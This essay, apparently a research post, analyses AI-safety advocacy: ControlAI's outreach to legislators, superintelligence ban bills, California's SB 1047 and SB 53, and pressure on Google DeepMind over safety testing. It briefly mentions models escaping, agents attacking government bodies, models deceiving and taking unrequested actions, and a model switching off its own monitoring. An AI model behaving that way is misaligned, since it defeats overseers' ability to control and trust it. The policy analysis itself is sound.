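ControlAI has persuaded more politicians to support its campaign publicly. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counts 125 British supporters by 5 May 2026, up from 112 in February. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so roughly 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. About half of the politicians ControlAI met who had not already backed the campaign signed afterwards. The campaign has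 since spread to Canada, where Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports having briefed more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025. More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement.

The British assessment comes from two members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI was able to comment on a draft, but the comparison with other campaigns is still useful. ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month with roughly three people working on Parliament. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on the European Union, gained about seven a month for a cause that most voters already supported. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law, gained about ten, but it had a far larger staff and only asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion. ControlAI's pace is impressive for a new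 and alarming subject, but other campaigns have matched it.

The statement gives a radical reason, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, for a mild request, that the government deliver the binding regulation it had already promised. A politician could sign without supporting a ban, so the number of signatories shows that a minority of MPs could safely talk about extinction while asking for ordinary regulation. It does not show that more extreme demands from others made this easier.

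Public pressure also produced few of the signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these directly won five to ten supporters, 4% to 8% of the total. Briefings produced most of the rest. The signatories were also mostly backbenchers, while AI companies concentrated on ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, the companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers, and ControlAI had about one.

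### Whether voters will follow

PauseAI argues that politicians need a constituency. A legislator who agrees in private takes a risk by saying so in public, and the risk is worth taking if voters care about the issue. This would explain why some members of Congress praised Soares's book but would not endorse it. The Big Ask, a climate campaign in which around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, is a good precedent. A climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign's launch and became law in 2008.

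AI campaigners have nothing on that scale. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people. In the same period, a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead.

A preregistered trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026 suggests that the choice of subject explains part of this gap. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The scores are relative and don't show the percentage of people who would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

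The trial weakens the case for building a mass movement on extinction, but it did not find that talk of extinction turns people against regulation. In separate experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, Hoes and Gilardi found that such talk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about more immediate harms. The main drawback seems to be that campaigners lose the chance to talk about something more motivating. The trial also tested ordinary adults, who cannot introduce bills, but ControlAI used the same subject to persuade about half of the uncommitted politicians it met. Campaigners may need different messages for legislators and for voters.

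It is then unclear what those voters would ask for. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, has argued against building a popular AI safety movement. He warns that people who join over electricity bills will want fewer data centres, leaving their leaders unable to drop that demand in exchange for mandatory testing. He also warns that one party may adopt the cause and the other turn against it. American polling gives the worry about data centres some support. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, cites a poll in which 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, with Democrats accounting for much of the increase.

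However, this movement already exists without safety campaigners, who can only decide whether to work with it. So far, opinion has not split neatly along party lines. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

### Small wins and poisoned wells

Some people in AI policy think the Overton window is a misleading image, because pushing for radical options may narrow the range that policymakers will consider. Policymakers have little time and judge proposals partly by who else supports them. If they first hear of the field through a demand that sounds absurd, they may dismiss everyone in it, including moderates. The alternative is a ratchet, in which advocates win a small change that opponents find hard to undo, making the next step smaller. Its supporters accept that an ideal movement might need both approaches.

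President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was the best American example offered for the ratchet argument, which holds that early rules make stronger ones easier to adopt. The order required developers to report information about frontier models to the government. The hope was that an office with that authority and experience would be easier to expand than to create from nothing. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Statutes are harder to reverse than executive orders but also harder to pass, so they support the ratchet argument only where a legislature will act.

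The evidence that radical proposals discredit moderate ones is mostly anecdotal. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. People in Washington later brought this up, sometimes in ways that made milder ideas sound more reasonable and sometimes as proof that people worried about AI wanted crazy things. Theory predicts both effects. When an advocate asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, they complained about visitors who didn't understand the process, and none said the ideas were too radical. But these policymakers had agreed to meetings, so the sample would miss anyone whom a radical reputation had driven away.

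In Britain, the same campaigners and MP moved from a mild proposal to a radical one. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the group worked with him on it, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Six months later Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Under the Overton argument, the radical demand should come first and make the modest one easier. Here the modest demand may have made the radical one easier by giving Sobel allies and practice. But this is at most a partial case of one step securing the next, because the House had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote in May.

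### California's two bills

The strongest evidence that an ambitious proposal can help a more modest one pass comes from California. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder Wiener bill that relies mainly on disclosure.

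SB 1047 and SB 53 have a documented connection. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and on the same day he announced that leading academics would help him find a workable alternative. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended greater transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener then expanded SB 53 to follow those recommendations. Without SB 1047, Newsom would have had much less reason to commission the report. Wiener had also learned from the earlier bill which clauses drew the most opposition. Anthropic had given SB 1047 only cautious support, but it endorsed SB 53.

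It is harder to say whether California would have passed such a law without SB 1047. By 2025 the leading companies had already published frontier safety frameworks, and the European Union had its own rules for the most capable models. A legislator starting afresh that year could have proposed something like SB 53. New York offers a rough comparison, since its legislature passed an AI safety bill in June 2025 without a vetoed predecessor, and the governor signed a softened version that December. But New York's legislators had watched the fight over SB 1047 and borrowed from it, so their success was not independent of that bill.

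Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047 disagree about the lesson of its veto. The friend believes the bill was slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares had advised the drafters to speak much more openly about extinction and to demand strict rules. He thinks politicians saw the bill as an attempt by established companies to regulate their competitors out of the market, and that its modest requirements made the warnings seem insincere. He describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, but it also included provisions on audits and liability.

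Soares concluded that the veto could not settle the argument, because he and his friend each had an explanation for it. SB 53 gives his friend somewhat more support, since the governor who had vetoed the stronger bill signed this weaker one. Soares could fairly reply that a transparency law is a small gain and that nobody has tried his approach.

SB 1047 probably did help to bring about SB 53. It was a detailed bill that had reached the governor's desk, and when he rejected it, he made a promise of further action that he then had to follow through on. A petition for a worldwide halt doesn't put a governor in that position, so the California case offers little to campaigners with more extreme demands. It supports working inside the legislature for a bill that could pass and that asks for somewhat more than its backers expect to get.

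### The ban bills of autumn 2026

Two ban bills appeared within about two weeks in September 2026. Sobel introduced the British one on 8 September. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it and that such bills very rarely become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among the signatories. These politicians endorsed a prohibition, whereas the 125 supporters in May had endorsed only regulation, so the range of positions that a British politician can take in public has grown.

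The government refused to support the bill but was more receptive to another of the letter's requests, that Burnham use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to pursue an international agreement. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Burnham told his party conference he would use the presidency to develop a global code on AI. This looks like the predicted pattern of a radical demand followed by a milder proposal from someone in power. But Burnham would have held the presidency anyway, and as a new prime minister looking for a subject to lead on, he had other reasons to choose AI.

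Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centres and because copyright law prevents companies from training large models there. A lawyer whom Breese quotes called this an overstatement. Training on unlicensed material exposes a company to lawsuits, which is not the same as a ban. Still, Narayan's claim that Britain had already carried out the idea suggests he did not think it ridiculous. He then used the claim to argue against legislating at all, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The demand for a ban had become respectable but had not produced a milder law. Parliament kept discussing the subject, and in November Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a debate led by an MP from Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

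In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold for the pause as 10^25 training operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably exceeded that in 2023, so the pause would cover models far weaker than today's best.

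Several milder proposals were already under way:

| Date in September 2026 | Proposal |
|---|---|
| 10 | A bipartisan Senate safety bill gains support |
| 14 | A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models |
| 15 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their AI bill |
| 18 | Newsom orders faster work on a California law for independent oversight |
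| 22 | Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announces a plan to regulate AI |
| 23 | Sanders and Casar unveil the ban |

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) is the earliest of these reports, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) covers the push by Hawley and Blumenthal. The dates make it unlikely that the ban bill created room for the others. Sanders and Casar had announced their plans earlier in the month, so sponsors of the milder proposals may have known the ban bill was coming, but bipartisan bills usually take longer than that to negotiate. The sponsors also had other motives. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) notes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, and companies that dislike following many different state laws would welcome that. Moore and Newsom are both possible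 presidential candidates in 2028.

Neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes a legislator who supports testing because they oppose a ban, which would be direct evidence for the Overton argument. Representative Ro Khanna called the same day for basic inspections and safety standards agreed with China, but he did not present them as the moderate alternative. The nearest example is Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate who runs the Alliance for Secure AI. He praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously and then asked for "a more measured approach". The proposed ban let him sound measured, as Holly Elmore predicted, but it did not change what he was asking for, since he had already called for a verifiable agreement between the United States and China on 2 September.

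The ban bill doesn't seem to have hurt the milder bills either. Neither report quotes an opponent who used it to discredit the milder ones. Such damage would be hard to find anyway, because Congress was already running out of time. A week before the ban bill appeared, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to act before the November elections as essentially gone. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is another option. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much stronger than Anthropic's own draft.

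The change among lab staff is easier to see. When Soares sought endorsements for a book in 2025, most people who worked in AI declined to comment. In September 2026, several current employees of AI companies publicly supported the ban bill. Cappelletti names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Endorsing a bill is different from endorsing a book, and these employees may be unusually bold. Still, staff of leading companies could now publicly support a position that conflicts with their employers' business plans. Their support for the bill doesn't show whether they can get anything more from those employers.

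### Incidents or campaigns

Many observers think events influenced politicians more than letters and briefings did. Campaigners had been calling for a pause since 2023, but Congress had done little before the flurry of proposals in September 2026. Breese attributes the growing pressure on the British government to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, and to reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

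Some of those reports came too late to explain the ban bills, since the American one appeared on 25 September and the Canadian one on 1 October. Earlier disclosures explain them better. Out-Law mentions that in the weeks before Sobel's speech, AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute had revealed models taking increasingly sophisticated actions nobody had asked for, including deception. Financial regulators around the world then issued warnings about frontier AI.

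Incidents and campaigns may also make each other more effective. An incident makes politicians want to respond, but they still need a bill. When concern rose in September, ControlAI had a draft law, a sponsor and a list of politicians who had already gone on the record. The same draft would probably have attracted much less attention a year earlier, and without a draft ready, British MPs might have expressed alarm and moved on. If so, campaigning in quiet years is partly preparation for an incident, and is worth more when one follows.

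This account fits the British events well, but it needs a comparison with a country where an incident occurred and campaigners had done little groundwork. Australia and Canada, where agents attacked government bodies, might provide one. ControlAI had spent more than a year briefing Canadian lawmakers, while lgonza does not list Australia among the countries where ControlAI works. If Canada legislates sooner or more strictly than Australia over the next year or two, that would be some evidence that the groundwork mattered, although the two countries differ in other ways.

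### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone firebombed the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI condemned the attack. The attack was a severe test for the whole field because research on radical flanks most often finds harm to moderates when the radicals are violent. If politicians had held AI campaigners collectively responsible, they would probably have refused meetings, withdrawn their names or stopped signing.

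ControlAI's count of British politicians who had signed rose from 112 in February to 125 in early May, though the rate slowed from eight a month to roughly four or five. But that period began well before the attack, and the organisation was expanding elsewhere at the time. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says its work in Canada and Germany roughly doubled in the two months before March. In July Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, found London politicians increasingly inclined to say it should, with the former Labour MP Luciana Berger leading the effort through ControlAI. By September more than 70 parliamentarians were backing a ban.

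Support might have grown even faster without the attack. The attack also happened in San Francisco, far from the politicians in Westminster, and ControlAI works through polite briefings, so they could easily distinguish it from an arsonist. A group such as Stop AI, which confronts OpenAI at its offices, had more to lose. OpenAI's staff had the strongest reason to turn against campaigners, but five months after the attack one of the company's safety researchers publicly supported the ban bill.

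## How insiders turn outside demands into company and government practice

Lab employees and politicians can say more in public about AI danger than they could in 2025, but this alone does not change how anyone tests or releases a model. Someone with access to a company or ministry has to turn a demand into something it can carry out. Part of the synergy claim is that insiders make outside pressure more valuable by doing this.

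### From a demand to a routine

Outside demands become company or government practice in four steps. First, outside pressure makes it hard to do nothing, because a company has to keep answering reporters or a minister has to keep answering letters. An insider then offers a version of the demand that the organisation could carry out. Next, management or the ministry gives that version staff, money and authority. Finally, the practice has to continue after the reporters have moved on.

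For example, campaigners who demand that companies test models before release can embarrass a company without knowing who inside it could act. An insider knows who has to deal with the embarrassment and can tell that person that a remedy exists. Without an insider, the pressure may reach only the press office, which will issue a statement.

The demand to "test before release" also leaves open which abilities to test for, who does the testing, how long they get and which results would delay the launch. Campaigners seldom know the systems well enough to answer these questions, and a company left to itself will prefer convenient answers. An insider can do better, but may also write a testing requirement so mild that it changes nothing.

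Insiders can draft a rule more easily than they can get the authority to enforce it. A rule that can delay a launch slows other teams down, and they will resist it unless someone senior tells them to comply. Insiders need outside pressure most at this point, because goodwill rarely persuades colleagues to miss a deadline. They will fail to get that authority if outside attention fades before management has committed people and money.

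Whether a safety practice lasts depends mostly on insiders, because staff who run the tests will notice when someone skips them and outside campaigners usually will not. The practice can still end if those staff leave, if an election replaces the officials who cared about it, or if its wording allows an exception whenever one is convenient.

If this account is right, outside pressure and inside work complement each other mainly on measures that are both costly and complicated. Insiders can introduce cheap measures without outside pressure. Pressure alone may be enough when one executive could meet a demand with a single decision.

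### What ten people can do without much support

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considers what insiders might achieve with almost no backing. He imagines an AI company in a hurry that talks about AI risk but does not take misaligned models very seriously. Ten employees do take them seriously, but they have little political capital, and the company keeps them because firing them would be more trouble than letting them work. Their safety measures can therefore use only a small share of the company's computing power, perhaps 3%. They must also be very easy for other teams to comply with, or the company will reverse them.

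Within those limits, the ten could gather evidence of danger to make the company more willing to act, install safeguards against a model escaping, and research how to build models that people could reasonably trust with more. Shlegeris thinks they could substantially reduce the risk from their company if they were thoughtful.

Readers of the essay disputed both limits. One put the computing budget nearer 0.3%, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, reasoning that ten people in a research staff of a thousand would get 1% by headcount, and less than that because management would value their work less than other people's. The reader thought 0.3% was still enough for useful research, but objected more strongly to the idea that the ten could avoid disturbing anyone. The reader argued that almost every useful measure makes somebody's work harder, with the main exception being checks on the company's internal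 use of its models after the fact.

This second objection matters more for the synergy claim. Outside pressure adds little if Shlegeris is right that many useful measures barely burden other teams, because ten people can then carry them out themselves. If his critic is right, the ten can do little until someone with authority makes the other teams cooperate, so pressure that produces such an order would matter much more. Another reader suggested partly avoiding the problem by choosing safety measures that also improve the product, such as catching attempts to make a model ignore its rules.

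In a second essay, *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris describes his own work as finding relatively cheap measures for AI companies and getting the companies to spend slightly more on them. He calls people who do this moderates, and those who campaign for costly restrictions radicals. He argues that moderates have better reasons to stay accurate, because company staff know the subject and notice when a moderate is bluffing, and because a moderate who makes a specific request can see whether anyone acts on it. Radicals mostly address people who know little about AI, and they have to get those people's attention first.

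Those arguments with company staff could also give a vague demand workable details. But Shlegeris, who does this work from outside the AI companies, believes that working inside one carries substantial risks to a person's judgement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the problem extends beyond employment. He said people who want to seem moderate gradually adopt beliefs that sound reasonable to one another. His example was a forecast from around 2021 that put the median date for human-level AI at about 2050. Other readers answered that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate methods, as Shlegeris partly does. That is true, but an insider who spends years learning what colleagues will accept may come to think that nothing beyond that is worth proposing.

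Anthony, who gave up a career in machine learning to volunteer for PauseAI, objected to Shlegeris's claim that radicals do not care how AI companies differ internally. Anthony cited a recent PauseAI campaign about specific promises by Google DeepMind, in which the campaigners had considered how its staff would feel. Anthony also admitted struggling to have a two-way conversation with people at frontier labs. If that is typical, campaigners seldom talk to the people who would carry out their demands, so they have to guess what is feasible.

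### Google DeepMind's testing promises

The campaign that Anthony mentioned left a dated record of both the pressure and the company's responses. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to consider outside evaluations as appropriate, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed out that Google had already promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on its major releases.

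On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, free for anyone to use, without publishing anything about safety testing. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives a timeline of the following weeks. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) covers the open letter PauseAI published in August, after its British members emailed their MPs asking them to sign.

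| Date in 2025 | Outside pressure | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Questions from TechCrunch | It had published no safety report because the release was experimental |
| 9 April | Questions from Fortune | It had tested the model before release, and a report was coming |
| 16 April | Continuing press attention | A first safety report, with no mention of outside testers |
| 28 April | Continuing press attention | A longer report that mentioned outside testers but did not name them |
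| 30 June | PauseAI protest | No names |
| 29 August | Letter from 60 parliamentarians and questions from TIME | Names of several testers, and confirmation that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model |

The letter probably led Google to disclose more. In April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked directly whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had taken part. In August, it told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode. The obvious difference in August was the parliamentarians' backing, although the answer may also have become less sensitive by then.

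Google answered that it had given the institute the model only after the public release, so the government's testers could not have influenced the decision to release it. Pressure had led the company to explain its testing, which is one of the Seoul promises, but it was too late to test that model before launch.

Campaigners had less influence on the earlier disclosures. Google told Fortune that a report was coming, and the first one appeared a week later. PauseAI's protest came more than two months after that. Reporters may have hurried the company, or it may simply have published when the report was ready.

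Reporting continued after the dispute. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published that November, gives more essential information than the cards for earlier models. The company also published the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a separate assessment of dangerous capabilities such as help with chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz was still disappointed that these documents did not name the outside testers. In a December post, Google DeepMind (2025) named three of them: Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

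Outside testing still depends on the company's discretion. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". An employee who wants more outside testing and a manager who wants less can both cite that wording.

This case at best partly supports the idea that insiders turn outside demands into company practice. As the idea predicts, pressure was followed by disclosure and then by a lasting improvement in reporting, but no public evidence shows who inside Google argued for fuller reports or whether the campaign helped them. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models also began to apply in August 2025, which gave Google another reason to document its testing.

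Some people who care about AI safety disliked the campaign. One critic argued that the promise to report a model's capabilities set no deadline, and that most of the danger comes from a company's own use of a model before release. The critic preferred a deadline a month after launch, because demanding a report on launch day could make staff rush their evaluations and neglect more important work. This is a good objection to a rule about publication dates, but a weaker one to the complaint about testing, since the Seoul text says that companies should assess risks before deployment.

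The critic also noted that Meta and xAI were doing far worse. Defenders replied that Google DeepMind was a natural target for British politicians because it was the only frontier company headquartered in Britain, and that few people knew it had fallen short. Those are sensible tactical reasons, but a company that sees the more careful firms attacked over their promises may promise less, which would leave insiders with fewer commitments to cite.

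### Advisers in Paris and at the OECD

In government, the number of people who can approve a measure affects how an insider should work. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël, co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, argues that influence over AI policy in France lies with the executive, where only a few connected people may matter. He says about 70% of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker.

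He distinguishes three ways to approach an official. Advocates using the "bazooka" deliver a prepared message regardless of what the official needs. This can work in a parliament with hundreds of members, because a bad meeting loses only one of them. In a ministry, it may end the advocates' access permanently. The "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on that month and sends a short note about it, even if it isn't the assistant's main concern. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to that concern. The assistant has then moved to the third approach, that of a trusted advisor, who can speak more frankly about severe risks.

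A useful note often shows an official that a measure is politically safe by pointing to another official document that already uses the same wording. Public opinion can serve the same purpose. CeSIA has a poll in which French supporters of "red lines" for AI, things that no AI system should be allowed to do, outnumbered opponents nine to one across party lines. Charbel-Raphaël uses it to reassure political advisers that they can push for such limits without risk. Public support helps an insider here, though campaigners may have had little to do with creating it.

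His clearest example of a change in official practice is the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a set of questions for AI companies to answer publicly. The G7 began it under the auspices of the OECD secretariat. CeSIA helped add a question on protection for whistleblowers and another on the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable unless the company reduces it. These additions went through the second and third steps, since an insider supplied the wording and an institution with authority adopted it. Their effect depends on the answers, because a company can reply vaguely or say that it has no threshold, and the questionnaire does not require it to adopt one.

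A colleague objected that Charbel-Raphaël was crediting insiders with results that outside pressure had made possible. He partly agreed, writing that English-language press coverage that took AI risk seriously had made access easier in many cases, but that someone still had to use that access. This concession carries some weight because it takes credit away from his own kind of work. But it concerns the general climate, and he does not trace either Hiroshima question to a campaign. The example therefore shows what insiders can add, but not that they needed outside pressure to do it.

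He also gave up his earlier claim that the general public has no power. He now thinks public concern is the main reason why protecting children has become the leading issue in some countries' AI policy. This suggests that public pressure can effectively determine which subject officials work on. A specialist who worries about losing control of AI may then spend months helping with child safety, as the useful-assistant approach recommends.

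Tom, a commenter who works closely with the French AI policy world, replied sharply to Charbel-Raphaël's account. He doubted that CeSIA's work had led to the wider successes that Charbel-Raphaël partly credited to it, and said that attribution in this field is very hard. Charbel-Raphaël edited the post to state that CeSIA had not been present for the vast majority of the events on his list. He pointed to a few contributions that outsiders can check or soon will be able to, including the Hiroshima amendments and part of a UNESCO draft on red lines. Confirming that such text exists is easier than establishing that nobody else would have proposed it.

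Tom's other complaint was that mistakes in invisible work go uncorrected. If an adviser gives poor advice in private, no critic sees it and the adviser's reputation does not suffer, whereas others can point out the mistakes of a public campaign. With only three or four officials to reach, one clumsy organisation can also ruin access for everyone without anybody finding out why.

He also worried about sycophancy, because an adviser whose access depends on being agreeable has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects and can end up slowing change. Charbel-Raphaël accepts that advisers must at some point say what they believe. Tom's remedy is for them to do so from the start and explain their reasoning, so that officials trust them for being right. That would make failure at the second step less likely, because an official could see what the adviser had left out of a milder proposal.

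Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI has made a related criticism of one of Charbel-Raphaël's main indicators of success, which is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Officials tend to cite wording they already found acceptable, so a high count may show that the adviser has adapted to the institution more than influenced it. A better measure would give more credit for recommendations that officials had at first rejected.

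Advisers can easily lose this kind of access, as Charbel-Raphaël acknowledges, because an election can remove every official they know. Parliaments and public opinion change more slowly. An insider may therefore contribute less at the fourth step in a ministry than in a company, unless the measure is already in a legal text that the next government would have to repeal.

### Quiet outreach, protest and refusal

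In *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientists Pinckney and Trilling (2025) studied institutions under pressure in a very different setting, using a random sample of periods in which elected governments were weakening democracy. They recorded what resistance campaigns did and how four kinds of institution that support a government responded. The sample was 35 cases between 1991 and 2021, according to *About Non-Cooperation*, a summary by the campaign group Free DC.

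Quiet diplomacy and relationship-building were the most effective ways to shift an institution's loyalty. When campaigns relied mainly on quiet outreach, the institution moved towards democracy about 39% of the time. When campaigns relied mainly on protest against the institution, the results were worse than with no campaign at all. On the face of it, this is evidence against the idea that protests outside an AI company will help the people inside.

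The same study contains the best argument for protest. Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism* reports that the chance of stopping the decline was 51.7% with a civil resistance movement and about 7.5% without one. The 7.5% is probably an estimate from a statistical model, because no whole number of cases out of 35 or fewer gives that figure. The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. A mass movement may change what happens to a country, while private conversations persuade a particular general or business leader to stop supporting the government.

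That combination may be complementary, but the figures cannot show it because they do not compare the success of quiet outreach with and without a mass movement. Activists may also talk quietly to institutions that are already wavering and protest against the most loyal ones, which would make protest look harmful even if it made no difference. The sample is small, shifts of loyalty are rare, and the results are correlations.

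The study also compared the actions insiders took after turning against the government. Noncooperation, such as refusing to carry out an order, succeeded about 67% of the time, and verbal protest about 33%. Again, insiders may refuse orders mainly when the government already looks weak. The ranking is still interesting because protest, verbal or physical, made up 57% of the 293 recorded actions.

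These numbers apply only loosely to AI companies. Dissenters in the study usually risked their careers and friendships rather than prison. Lab employees face similar risks, though they may also give up valuable shares. But a company can often give refused work to someone else. Refusal is also nearly the opposite of what Shlegeris's ten employees do, since they depend on being easy to tolerate and could quickly lose that tolerance by refusing publicly. The 67% figure is therefore evidence for a different inside strategy, in which staff withhold their labour, and we can infer little from it about staff who draft workable safety measures.

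Two business cases show how quickly firms can give way. Just Security's *When Loyalties Shift* describes how Disney put the talk show *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* back on the air after a consumer boycott and objections to its suspension from entertainers and shareholders. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, called for troops in San Francisco, then apologised after criticism from staff, former staff and the investor Ron Conway. Conway also resigned from the board of the company's philanthropic arm. In both cases, people with a stake in the company objected alongside the general public.

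The article gives these examples to encourage protest, so they don't show how often companies give in. Both demands were also easy to meet, since Disney had to restore an existing programme and Benioff had to retract a statement. Neither needed an insider to design a new practice. A company that agrees to test its models properly has to find staff, computing power and several weeks in the schedule for each new model.

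### Work that only looks good

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, one participant opposed mass campaigning, arguing that AI companies under heavy public pressure would choose safety work that looks good to the public over work that does the most good. In the extreme case, compliance and public relations departments would replace the existing safety teams. The participant thought that this was already happening slightly, and that technical alignment research would suffer most because the best of it is detailed and hard to explain.

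The same participant conceded that pressure has one huge advantage, in that it gets more done. But they expected a division of labour between campaigners and insiders, like the one Holly Elmore proposed, to work only where the right policy is fairly clear, and they did not think this was true of AI alignment.

The Google DeepMind case fits the objection in one respect, because the public can easily ask for the names of outside testers and a company can easily publish them, but the names don't show how long the testers had or what they could examine. Mowshowitz suggests that well-known testers should be able to confirm the basic facts of a company's report when it is released. This would make it harder for a company to look good without good testing, because someone outside its control would have to vouch for the report.

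Insiders can help design such checks, so the objection that pressure rewards looking good is also an argument for having insiders turn demands into practice, as well as an argument against pressure. The objection is most persuasive for research, where the public cannot tell a deep result from a shallow one and a campaign could push money towards whatever makes the better announcement. It is less persuasive for demands that outsiders can verify, such as early access for a government institute or the reporting of serious incidents. Charbel-Raphaël complains that campaigners sometimes neglect these modest requests while they pursue a moratorium.

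### Whether public attacks cost insiders their standing

Campaigns might also harm the insiders who would put their demands into practice. One reader of Shlegeris's essay imagined a company deciding that employees who worry about misalignment are a constant source of trouble and no longer hiring them. Managers could reach that conclusion after a protest even if their own staff had nothing to do with it. The company could also keep its teams apart, or move its most advanced work to a small trusted group, and the remaining safety staff would not know what to fix.

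If this happened, pressure would obstruct inside work at the second step by removing the person who writes the workable version. The results on protest against institutions make this danger worth taking seriously, since people who feel attacked may unite against their critics. But Elmore expected public suspicion to give outside testers bargaining power, and it might also give some to a company's own safety staff. Both effects could occur in the same company, with managers giving safety staff more public prominence but less influence over decisions.

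Campaigners can reduce the risk by criticising a broken promise instead of the people who work on safety. PauseAI's case against Google DeepMind rested on commitments the company had signed, so an employee could support it in a meeting by asking why Google had not kept them. It would be much harder for an employee to repeat a demand to halt all frontier development.

This harm would be hard to detect, because outsiders don't hear about researchers a company decided not to hire. Hiring records would help. If, after a campaign, safety teams shrank at the companies it targeted but kept growing at similar companies it did not target, that would be evidence for the objection.

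## How safety work inside labs gives outsiders evidence to act on

Insiders can also help outsiders directly by telling them what has gone wrong. Most of the evidence about frontier models is inside the companies that build them, and a campaigner or prosecutor cannot discover from outside that a model has switched off its own monitoring. If a safety researcher discovers it and the finding becomes public, outsiders can cite it in a lawsuit or a bill.

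The researcher first needs access to the model, its logs and enough computing power to study them. The company then has to permit publication or let an outside evaluator in. Staff who pass on bad news need some protection, because they can lose their jobs. Finally, the news has to reach someone who can act on it, such as a court that can order a company to change its practices.

### The attack on Hugging Face

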